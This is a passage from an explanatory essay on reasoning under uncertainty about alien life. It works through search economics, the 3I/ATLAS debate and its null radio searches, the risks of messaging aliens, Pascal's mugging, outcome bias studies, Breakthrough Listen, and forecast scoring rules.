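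### Treating "probably not" as "no"

The rabbit and the skunk come from *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), which tested whether people take their less likely beliefs into account. In one experiment, participants read about a lake that had lost two species. One kind of snail could have caused both losses, or two other kinds could have caused one each. Participants who thought the single snail was at least as likely as the pair gave it an average credence of 66%, and gave the pair 34%.

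The participants then estimated the chance that the lake also had a growth of bacteria. When the text said that the single snail "usually" brought bacteria, instead of "occasionally", the average estimate rose from 60% to 71%. The same change for the pair of snails left the estimate at about 60%, though by a rough calculation it should have risen by about five points. Although the participants had given the pair a one-in-three chance of being responsible, they reasoned as if it had none.

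Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) report the same pattern across eight studies in *Belief digitization*. They think it happens because people find it hard to imagine what would follow in more than one hypothetical world. In the 2015 experiments, people could do the calculation when the researchers gave them all the necessary probabilities, which is a good reason to write the numbers down.

Someone who goes from "there are probably no aliens within range" to "there is no point in listening" seems to be making this mistake. The experiments tested predictions, though, not decisions about whether to search. Rounding down also does less harm when the neglected possibility is less likely. Ignoring a 34% chance is a serious error, but ignoring a one-in-a-billion chance is usually harmless unless a great deal depends on it.

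### Seven searches

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is there to find. If so, each search independently has a 10% chance of finding it. A find is worth 1,000 units and each search costs 0.5 units. The first search succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so it is worth 1 unit on average, twice its cost.

If it fails, the credence falls and the next search is worth less. A search pays as long as

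credence × detection probability × value of a find > cost of the search

With these numbers, the credence has to be above 0.5%.

| Failed searches so far | Credence that the thing is there | Expected gain from one more search, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.81% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.66% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.59% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.53% | 0.03 |
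| 7 | 0.48% | −0.02 |

The seventh search is barely worth doing, and the eighth is not. Further failures would only lower the credence, so the best policy is to stop at the first find or after seven failures.

If the thing is there, seven searches find it with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The chance of a find is therefore about 0.52%, which is worth 5.2 units. The searcher makes 6.98 searches on average, which cost 3.5 units, so the expected gain is about 1.7 units. But 99.5% of the time the searcher finds nothing and loses 3.5 units.

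A searcher can stop without concluding that the thing isn't there. Their credence has only fallen from 1% to 0.48%, and if a cheaper search became available, it would make sense to start again.

The best number of searches depends heavily on the prior. Someone with a prior of 10% should make up to 30 searches, while someone with a prior of 0.1% should make none, even if they agree on how strong the evidence from each search is. Doubling the value of a find raises the number from 7 to 14. A 20% chance that the method can't detect the target at all lowers it from 7 to 5, because each failure is also evidence that the method doesn't work.

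### When finding nothing is useful

Searching offers a chance of finding aliens, but a null result can also be valuable if it changes what somebody does next.

Suppose a space agency is considering sending a probe to an object that has a 5% chance of being something extraordinary. Confirming that would be worth 1,000 units, and the probe costs 30. Launching it is worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 30 = 20 units on average, so the agency intends to go ahead. But it could first scan the object with a telescope for 1 unit. If the object is extraordinary, the scan has an 80% chance of detecting a sign of it, and it never gives a false alarm.

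There is a 4% chance that the scan picks up a sign. If it does, the agency launches the probe and gains 970 units. If it doesn't, the agency's credence falls to about 1% and the probe would be worth only about 10 units, so the agency cancels it. The expected value of this plan is 0.04 × 970 − 1 = 37.8 units, nearly twice that of launching without a scan.

All of the improvement comes from the null result, which saves the agency from an expensive mission that would probably fail. If the agency would launch regardless of the result, the scan would waste 1 unit. Information of this kind has value only if some possible result would change a decision.

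A null result can also help people design a better search. The pilot search opposite the Sun found nothing, but *When Should We Listen for Alien Signals?* (Cowing, 2026) describes it as the foundation for the much larger survey.

### The interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025, a telescope in Chile detected the third object known to have entered the Solar System from interstellar space. The first, 1I/'Oumuamua, passed through in 2017 and is still hard to classify. The second, 2I/Borisov, was a comet. Astronomers soon had good evidence that the third, 3I/ATLAS, was a comet too, but the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb argued that they should take seriously the possibility that it was alien technology.

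In July 2025, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb set out the hypothesis in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said that they did not necessarily believe the hypothesis. They analysed it because the consequences for humanity could be dire if it were true, and because doing so was fun.

They listed nine considerations in its favour. For example, 3I/ATLAS would pass close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and they calculated that an object on the same path but arriving at a random time would have at most a 0.005% chance of passing as close to all three. They got this by multiplying the separate chances for the three planets, which were 5.5%, 4.0% and 2.2%.

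This number is the probability of such a path if 3I/ATLAS is natural, not the probability that 3I/ATLAS is natural. To use it as evidence, we also need to know how likely a spacecraft would be to take this path, which nobody knows. Hibberd and colleagues also chose the three planets after seeing the path. The object stayed well away from Earth, the only planet known to have life, and they explained this as a way of avoiding our attention. If they would have counted a close approach to Earth as suspicious too, the distance from Earth is not evidence for a spacecraft. The approach to Venus was also not very close. The object passed it at 0.65 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, more than twice the distance between Earth and Venus at their closest.

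The paper's other considerations included the lack of any sign of gas escaping from the object, but observers soon found the gas and dust that surround an active comet. It also predicted that a visit to Earth would most likely happen between 21 November and 5 December 2025, but nothing arrived.

Jason Wright, the astronomer who helped to measure the cosmic haystack, became one of Loeb's main critics. According to ScienceAlert, Wright thought that only four of the ten anomalies Loeb eventually listed really interested planetary scientists, including the comet's high nickel content. Loeb also listed a tail pointing towards the Sun, but IFLScience's *Avi Loeb Says Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Is Most Likely Natural* quotes Wright's reply that scientists had understood for 50 years how this happens. In Jalopnik's *Scientists Are Now Bickering About Whether 3I/ATLAS Exploded*, Wright says that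 any object from another planetary system will be anomalous, and that the question is whether it is anomalous enough to suggest that it isn't a comet.

Loeb told Cambridge Day that 3I/ATLAS was "probably a natural object", but that scientists have a duty to consider an unlikely event when its implications are huge. This is a sound reason to make observations, and the seven-search example uses the same reasoning. But huge implications raise only the value of a find, not the probability of an artificial origin, so they can't make up for weak evidence that the object is a spacecraft.

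In *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, Szocik and Loeb (2026) defend the Loeb Scale, which ranks interstellar objects from ordinary to confirmed technology. Its creators, who include Loeb, put 3I/ATLAS at Level 4, the lowest level at which they formally consider technology. Szocik and Loeb treat this ranking as a reason to gather evidence, not as an estimate of how likely the object is to be artificial. They would make more observations only if these could distinguish between explanations and were worth the resources, and would stop once natural explanations were adequate or further work was unlikely to help.

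They also accept the philosopher Christopher Cowie's warning that a poor natural explanation for 'Oumuamua does not make an artificial one probable. The artificial explanation may be even worse, and the right natural one may not have occurred to anybody yet.

This is a sensible policy, but a public scale makes it hard to follow. People who hear that an object has reached Level 4 are likely to take that as a claim about aliens, however often scientists tell them otherwise. Szocik and Loeb recognise that this could cause false alarms and damage the field's credibility. The calculation should include these harms of publicising a search along with the telescope time.

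### What the radio searches cost and found

Several teams searched 3I/ATLAS for narrowband radio signals. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, began observing it with the Allen Telescope Array in California about 23 hours after its discovery was reported. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, observed it the day before its closest approach to Earth. Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, used the world's largest single-dish radio telescope, in China.

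| Telescope | Time spent on the comet | Frequencies | Weakest transmitter it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Telescope Array | 7.25 hours | 1 to 9 GHz | 10 to 110 watts |
| Green Bank | 1 hour | 1.1 to 11.7 GHz, with a gap | 0.1 watts |
| FAST | about 4 hours | 1.05 to 1.45 GHz | 0.003 watts |

A mobile phone transmits about 1 watt. The searches were much more sensitive than searches of stars because the comet was so close. All three found nothing. The Allen Telescope Array picked up nearly 74 million narrowband signals, which software reduced to 211, and people traced all of those to human technology. The team also discarded 16% of the frequency band because of interference. The FAST team was left with seven odd signals that appeared only when the telescope pointed at the comet, but their frequencies matched combinations of frequencies produced by the telescope's own electronics.

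The searches rule out a steady narrowband transmitter above these powers that was transmitting in all directions during the observations, at frequencies the teams could search. They would have missed a silent probe, or one whose beam pointed away from Earth. Sheikh and colleagues note that the Voyager spacecraft will themselves be silent by the time they reach other stars.

Li and colleagues tried to turn the null results into an upper limit on the probability that an object like this has a transmitter. The limit from all the searches together was about 1 in 28,000 with one prior and about 1 in 230 with another. Both priors capped the probability at 1 in 200, so with the second the searches barely lowered the limit. They say that these limits are only illustrative.

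Sofia Sheikh, who led the Allen Telescope Array search, was not surprised by the result. She told Mogensen (2026, *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*) that all the evidence had pointed to an icy rock. She still thought the search was worthwhile, both as practice for the next object and because astronomers need to know what natural objects look like to recognise one that isn't natural.

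Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects*, recommend checking interstellar objects systematically, since astronomers expect to find many more in the next decade. Radio telescopes have searched all three known interstellar objects without success. With 95% confidence, we can conclude only that fewer than about 63% of such objects have a transmitter that the searches would have detected. Three hundred null results would lower that limit to 1%.

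The searches reportedly took about 12 hours of observing with the three telescopes, plus calibration, computing and the researchers' time. Suppose they cost $100,000 in total and had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a transmitter. They would then be worthwhile if a discovery were worth more than $100 billion, which many people would accept, even without counting what the teams learned for next time. If the chance were one in a billion, the discovery would have to be worth $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Whether the searches were worthwhile would then depend on numbers that nobody can estimate well.

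### Sending messages to aliens

A failed search wastes some money, but sending a message could do far more damage, because there is a small chance that whoever receives it is dangerous, and nobody can call back a radio signal. People have already sent several messages. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope to beam one at a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. In 2017 METI (Messaging Extraterrestrial Intelligence) International helped to send music to a planetary system 12 light-years away.

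Its founder, the psychologist Douglas Vakoch, argued in a 2016 article, *In defence of METI*, that staying silent would not protect us, because any civilisation able to cross interstellar space could already have picked up our radio and television signals. He also thinks somebody has to transmit first, since if every civilisation only listens, none will hear anything.

The astrophysicist and science-fiction writer David Brin opposes sending messages to aliens until there has been a wide international discussion. He argues that radio leakage is much fainter than a deliberate beam, and that a small group has no right to take this risk for everyone else.

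Brin is right about the leakage. Croft's survey showed that astronomers with telescopes like ours could not detect a copy of Earth even around nearby stars. Vakoch may still be right about civilisations far more advanced than we are. The decision depends on how much a message raises the chance of disaster. A message would raise it mainly if some civilisation could harm us and either could not detect us without the message, or already knew about us and would act only if we called. Both possibilities seem unlikely, but nobody can show that they are negligible.

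A very small increase in risk can outweigh a larger chance of a benefit if the possible harm is great enough. Suppose a message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a friendly reply worth 1,000 units, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with a loss of a million units. The friendly reply is a hundred times more likely, but its expected value is only 0.1 units, while the expected loss from the disaster is 1 unit, so it is better not to send the message.

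These numbers are invented, and more optimistic ones would reverse the answer. But there are two further reasons for caution. First, anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can act alone, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. If sending were a mistake, and each of ten groups independently had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it was safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them sent a message. Second, we would lose little by waiting. A reply from 12 light-years away would take at least 24 years to arrive, so another decade of listening and discussion would delay any benefit without preventing it. Listening first might also reveal who is out there before we announce ourselves, which could change the decision.

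### Tiny probabilities of vast value

This reasoning counts against sending a message if the possible disaster is bad enough, however unlikely it is, and supports any search if the possible discovery is valuable enough, however unlikely the search is to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem, which Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but admits there is a tiny chance that he is telling the truth. The mugger then promises more, until the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive.

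Pascal could reply that the promise becomes less credible as the reward grows. This reply works only if his credence falls at least as fast as the reward rises, and it is hard to justify being that confident that the promise is false. Without some limit, a person who maximises expected value would spend their life on whichever far-fetched possibility had the largest stakes.

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. His own threshold is about one in two quadrillion, though he allows other people to choose differently. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men do not worry about.

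The effect of any threshold depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a survey consists of a million one-minute observations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would skip every observation, even though the whole survey has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding something. To avoid this, they would have to judge the survey as a whole, but there is no obvious rule for how much to group together.

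Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that ignoring small probabilities leads to worse problems than taking them into account. Most people would agree that a 99.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives is better than saving one life for certain. Suppose we keep reducing the probability by 0.1% of its value, each time increasing the number of lives enormously. If each change is an improvement, then after about 46,000 of them, a chance of less than one in 10²⁰ of saving some enormous number of lives is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, you have to say either that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any gain, however large, or that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

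The argument is hard to fault, but it is difficult to apply because it assumes that we know the probabilities, and in practice somebody has to guess them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2011 essay that we should not take rough estimates of expected value literally. He said we should treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior about how much good actions of that kind usually do.

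In a simple version of this model, the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate X has a standard error as large as X itself, the posterior expected value is

X / (1 + X²)

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. A very large but unreliable estimate is therefore a weaker reason to act than a modest one.

This explains why Pascal should keep his wallet, but the result depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve gives almost no credence to values a thousand standard deviations from its centre, so choosing one nearly rules out vast benefits in advance. With a prior that allowed for rare but enormous successes, the large estimate would shrink much less. Karnofsky's advice is best taken as a warning that an expected value based on guesswork shouldn't override everything else we know, and it doesn't show that we can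 ignore extreme outcomes.

### Which decisions about aliens this affects

The case for most searches doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In the model of Sandberg and colleagues, there is a 48% chance that the average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is at least 1, and looking for microbes on Mars or gases in the atmospheres of other planets would teach us a lot even if nothing lives there. People can reasonably disagree about whether these projects are worth the money without appealing to astronomical stakes. The case for the radio searches of 3I/ATLAS came closer to depending on tiny probabilities, but the searches were cheap enough to justify as practice. The case for a spacecraft mission sent only to check for alien technology would have depended on a very small probability of a very large reward.

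Expected value can't settle whether to send messages, because both the feared disaster and the hoped-for benefits could be immense, the probabilities are guesses, and a small change in the stakes or the probabilities can reverse the answer. The better argument for waiting is that sending is irreversible and little is lost by waiting. Expected value has the same problem with defending Earth against a comet in case it is hostile, which Hibberd and colleagues thought might be necessary if their hypothesis were true.

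The possibility of near aliens involves both kinds of decision. Vinding claims that even a 1 in 10,000 chance that they are here would make the question worth exploring, but adds that it need not weigh heavily in our decisions. That chance is right at Buffon's threshold for what we may ignore, and far above Monton's. At that credence, one more search in the seven-search example would have an expected value of 0.01 units and use up 0.5, so a find would have to be worth 50,000 units instead of 1,000 to justify the search. It is easy to believe that a find would be valuable enough to justify a few researchers' time, or better sensors that would also identify drones and balloons.

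Vinding also suggests that, if near aliens exist, we might shape the future mostly by changing how they behave. This is much harder to act on, because we would have to multiply the chance that they are here by the chance that anything we do affects them. We also don't know whether the effect would be good or bad, so even a vast possible value doesn't help us decide what to do.

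## Judging a decision by how it turned out

Someone who searches only while each search is worth doing will usually find nothing. In the seven-search example this happened 99.5% of the time, even though no other policy was better. Anyone who judged the decision by its result would almost always call it a mistake.

A decision is good if it was the best choice given the options, the odds, the stakes, and what the person knew or could easily have found out. The result also depends on luck. For example, a lottery ticket with one chance in 100 of paying $500 is a good buy at $2, even if it loses. At $20, the same ticket has an expected loss of $15.

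| | The ticket wins | The ticket loses |
|---|---|---|
| Buying at $2 | Good decision, good result: gains $498 | Good decision, bad result: loses $2 |
| Buying at $20 | Bad decision, good result: gains $480 | Bad decision, bad result: loses $20 |

Ranking these people by their results puts the one who overpaid and won above the one who paid a sensible price and lost. A single draw usually doesn't show which decision was better, but over a thousand draws the buyer who paid the sensible price would gain about $3,000 and the one who overpaid would lose about $15,000.

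Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, calls the mistake of judging a decision by its result "resulting". Her example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, when the Seattle Seahawks were one yard from winning and threw a pass instead of running. The other team intercepted it, and commentators called the pass one of the worst decisions in the sport's history. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?*, teams in general scored slightly more often by running (54%) than by passing (48%), but Seattle's runner, Marshawn Lynch, had scored on only 45% of his runs from that distance over five seasons. The choice was close, and the interception did not make it a bad one.

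### The experiments

Decision analysts take this distinction for granted. Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*) tested whether other people do. They gave participants descriptions of decisions, including the odds and the outcome of each.

In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One decision was about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher.

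Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but all seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. So had the four of the eight who thought they had ignored the outcomes.

People might suspect that a doctor knew something the description left out, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated the decision 15.1 on average if they read that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they read that it would have won.

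In the last experiment, 111 students each imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is mostly black, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost the first draw had therefore chosen better than the one who won it. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

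Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. A death draws attention to the arguments against operating, though their measurements only partly supported this. Some participants seemed to think of luck as a lasting trait, and wrote that a good outcome showed the doctor "has good luck with his decisions". People may also be taking the usually reliable rule that bad results come from bad decisions and applying it where it doesn't hold.

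The first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both versions of a case and could remember their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. Both differences are large, at 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations.

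Unlike in the original study, most participants in the replication thought it was right to consider the outcome. Only 44 said that it should not count, and they also rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. So the 1988 students were biased by their own standards, while most people in the larger sample had a standard that decision analysts would reject. But the replication's participants rated the decision before they were asked whether the outcome should count, so some may have been justifying their ratings.

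The bias also appears when money is at stake. In an experiment in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), people judged workers partly by luck even though they could see exactly how much effort each had made. Having independent third parties judge instead did not help, and people who could avoid learning about the luck chose to learn about it anyway. In *Outcome bias in managerial decisions*, van Ours (2026) found that football clubs in Europe's five biggest leagues tended to replace managers because of recent results rather than how well the team had played.

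Judging by results may even affect decisions before there is a result. Lewis and Simmons (2020) expected people to try harder to improve their chances when those chances were low, but found the opposite. Raising the chance of a discovery from 0.05% to 0.1% adds the same expected value as raising it from 50% to 50.05%, but if people behave as they did in these experiments, they will care less about the first and neglect improvements to any search that will probably fail.

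### When a result is evidence about the decision

Baron and Hershey did not claim that results are always irrelevant. Participants in their experiments knew everything the decision maker knew, but in real life we usually don't. If a space shuttle explodes, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly and to set up an inquiry. Results can also improve later decisions. For example, when we draw cards from an unknown deck, we learn something about which cards are in it.

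This makes it harder to prove that people are biased. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised other studies for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing "if p, then q; q; therefore p". But the probabilistic version need not be a fallacy, because a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision without proving it, just as a wet pavement is evidence of rain. Lipshitz also argued, correctly, that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether it is a bias.

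How strong the evidence is depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a good plan succeeds with probability g and a poor one with probability b. A success favours the good plan by g / b, and a failure changes the odds that the plan was good by a factor of

(1 − g) / (1 − b)

If a good plan succeeds with probability g = 0.001 and a bad one with probability b = 0.0005, a failure multiplies the odds that the plan was good by 0.999 / 0.9995, or about 0.9995. A success multiplies them by 2. The table compares this case with others in which a good plan is also twice as likely to succeed as a bad one, for someone who starts with even odds that the plan was good.

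| Good plan succeeds | Poor plan succeeds | Credence that the plan was good, after a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.99% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 2% | 67% |

A failure is strong evidence that something was wrong with a plan if good plans almost always work, but it is almost no evidence if even good plans almost always fail. In the second case, we would need nearly 1,400 independent failures by the same planner to halve the odds that the planner's methods were good.

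The success of a long shot is also weaker evidence of a good plan than it looks. If there are ten poor plans for every good one, and good plans succeed twice as often, a success raises the odds that the plan was good only from 1:10 to 2:10, a probability of about 17%, because most of the successes would come from poor plans.

### Breakthrough Listen

On 20 July 2015, at the Royal Society in London, Stephen Hawking, Frank Drake and others announced Breakthrough Listen, a project with $100 million to spend over ten years. The plan was to search several thousand of the nearest stars closely for radio and laser signals, survey a million stars less deeply, search the plane of the Galaxy and nearby galaxies, and work towards monitoring the whole sky. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) is an insiders' history of the project.

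The programme did most of this. Its first two surveys at Green Bank took about 1,445 hours and covered 692 and then 1,327 nearby stars. Other teams in the programme searched the centre of the Galaxy, 97 nearby galaxies, and planets passing in front of their stars. The large survey runs on MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa, where a computer system analyses the data while other astronomers use the telescope for their own work. The survey has made about 1.2 million usable observations since mid-2022. The programme has not found any aliens, but it has produced more than 200 papers and a public archive, and its equipment has been useful for studying pulsars and brief radio flashes from distant galaxies.

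Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* examines what the programme has done to justify the money. It notes that Yuri Milner, the billionaire who funded the programme, never said outright that it had to find aliens to succeed. That is the right way to set up a long shot. Even a well-designed search would almost certainly find no aliens, so judging searches by whether they find any wouldn't separate good designs from bad ones.

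Suppose that in 2015 the chance of a detection was one in 1,000. The programme was then worth its $100 million cost if a detection was worth more than $100 billion, even ignoring anything else it achieved. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would need a detection to be worth $100 trillion, so they could reasonably have opposed the programme when it began, and their objection would be just as good today. The complaint that "they spent $100 million and found nothing" is different, because the programme would have found nothing 999 times in 1,000 even if it was a good idea.

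Other criticisms concern the plan, and some are fair:

- **Checking candidate signals.** The team found a narrowband signal in data from the Parkes telescope in Australia that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was the first to pass all the programme's filters. Only then did researchers develop a full procedure for checking such signals. They found similar ones when the telescope pointed elsewhere and concluded that the source was human technology. MacMahon and Czech say that the procedure should exist before the signal arrives. This isn't just hindsight, since anyone sorting through millions of human signals should expect that one will eventually get through.
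- **The slow start of the million-star survey.** The survey was a founding goal, but it took seven years to begin, and in its first three years the MeerKAT system processed about 900,000 beams, not all of them usable. It therefore probably reached a million stars only after the ten years were over. MeerKAT itself was not finished in 2015, which excuses some of the delay.
- **Deleted recordings.** The Green Bank equipment could record about 86 terabytes an hour, so the team usually kept a processed version and deleted the original. Better software can't recover whatever the processing removed. Keeping everything would have been very expensive, though, so this may still have been the right choice.
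- **Missed signals.** The UCLA tests with artificial signals suggest that software of the kind the early surveys used would miss most signals whose frequency drifts quickly.

The last of these shows why silence helps so little in judging the plan. Suppose better software would have doubled the chance of a detection, from 0.0005 to 0.001. Ten years without a detection would be almost equally likely with either version, so nobody could tell from the silence which one the team had used. The UCLA tests could reveal the software's weakness because they did not depend on aliens existing.

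The silence is evidence that powerful transmitters are not very common, so it slightly lowers the expected value of repeating the same search. But a person can decide not to pay for another ten years of searching and still think the first ten were worth paying for.

### If aliens turned up tomorrow

If astronomers confirmed an alien signal tomorrow, a person whose dream had made them certain that aliens exist would turn out to be right. They would still have reasoned badly, because they would have had the same dream and the same certainty if there were no aliens.

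Discovering aliens would not show that the people who had claimed to be certain of their existence knew something. Suppose there was a 10% chance that aliens existed, and that 1% of people had a reliable source of knowledge about them, while the other 99% would claim to be certain that aliens exist whether or not they do. A person with a reliable source would say "yes" only if there were aliens, so hearing someone claim certainty lowers the chance that they have such a source from 1% to about 0.1%. The discovery raises it back to 1%, so we have no more reason to think they are well informed than we did before they spoke.

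If a sceptic was "99% sure that we won't detect anything this year" because decades of searches had found nothing, and we then detected something, the sceptic would be wrong about the result but might have reasoned well. To find out, we would have to go back to the evidence they had. Baron and Hershey recommend this for decisions that turn out badly, which they would analyse again from the point of view of the person who made the decision, at the time. Hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, makes this difficult. People who know how something turned out overestimate how probable it would have seemed to others who didn't know. Writing down the probability and the reasons in advance is a good protection against this.

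### Calibration and scoring rules

We can judge a person's probabilities more fairly if we have many of them. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. On the eve of the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver's website gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance. Trump's victory did not prove the forecast wrong, as many people thought, because events with a 29% chance should happen almost three times in ten. We could check the site's calibration by collecting all the events to which it gave about a 29% chance and counting how many happened.

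A good forecaster needs more than calibration. Where it rains on 20% of days, someone who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A scoring rule measures calibration and usefulness together. The best-known one, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 20% averages 0.16. One who correctly identifies half of the days as certain to be dry, and says 40% on the rest, averages 0.12.

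The logarithmic rule is an alternative. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two rules treat extreme confidence very differently, as we can see by scoring the claim that a search will find nothing:

| Stated probability of finding nothing | Brier, if it finds nothing | Brier, if it finds something | Logarithmic, if it finds nothing | Logarithmic, if it finds something |
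|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating their real credence. For the Brier rule this is easy to prove. If the credence is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is

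q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Exaggerating therefore always worsens the expected score, but sometimes only slightly. Someone whose real credence is 99%, and who rounds it up to 100%, expects to score 0.01 instead of 0.0099.

Suppose two people make the same 1,000 claims, and ten turn out to be false. One was 99% confident in every claim and the other was 100% confident. Their total Brier scores are almost the same, at 9.9 and 10 respectively, but their total logarithmic penalties are 56 and infinity.

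The logarithmic rule separates near-certainty from certainty better, and it fits with Bayes' rule because the difference between two people's penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If one person gave 1% to what happened and the other gave 0.01%, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in the first person's favour. But one false claim of certainty, perhaps only a slip of the pen, ruins an otherwise excellent record. That seems fair if the person really meant 100%, since they said there was no chance of being wrong.

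### One event, and questions that come up only once

As with the coelacanth, one surprise proves that 100% confidence was mistaken, but not that 99% confidence was. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 100 independent claims with 99% confidence has a 63% chance of being wrong at least once.

A failed prediction is still evidence about the forecaster. Suppose we are 95% sure that a forecaster is calibrated, and think there is a 5% chance that the things they call 99% likely happen only 90% of the time. We pick one of these 99% claims at random, and it turns out to be false. That is ten times as likely if they are overconfident, so the odds that they are calibrated fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, or about 66%. We should trust them much less, but they are still probably calibrated.

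Usually, though, we hear about the claim because it was false, not because we picked it at random, and nobody reports the other 99. If the full record shows one failure in 100 claims, it supports the forecaster, favouring "calibrated" over "right 90% of the time" by about 1,250 to 1.

Some questions have no such record. Either there is another civilisation in the Galaxy now or there isn't, and we can't run the Galaxy a thousand times to see how often there is one. We can still do several things:

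- **Use the person's record on other questions.** Someone whose 99% claims about elections, medicine and sport are false one time in ten probably isn't right 99% of the time about aliens. A good record is less reassuring, because those subjects provide quick corrections and the search for aliens hasn't.
- **Score smaller questions that have answers.** A person's views about aliens often imply predictions about whether a disputed molecule will be confirmed on a distant planet, or whether next year's candidate signals will turn out to be human.
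- **Examine the reasoning.** We can ask where the prior came from, how likely the silence would be if the person were wrong, and whether they have allowed for all the searches failing for one shared reason.
- **Compare people who answered the same question.** If somebody does find aliens, the person who gave it 1% will have done better than the person who gave it 0.01%, even though both thought it very unlikely.

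The last comparison can't show whether 1% was the correct probability. Someone who had said 50% on a whim would have scored better than both, so for one-off questions we have to look at the score and the reasons together.
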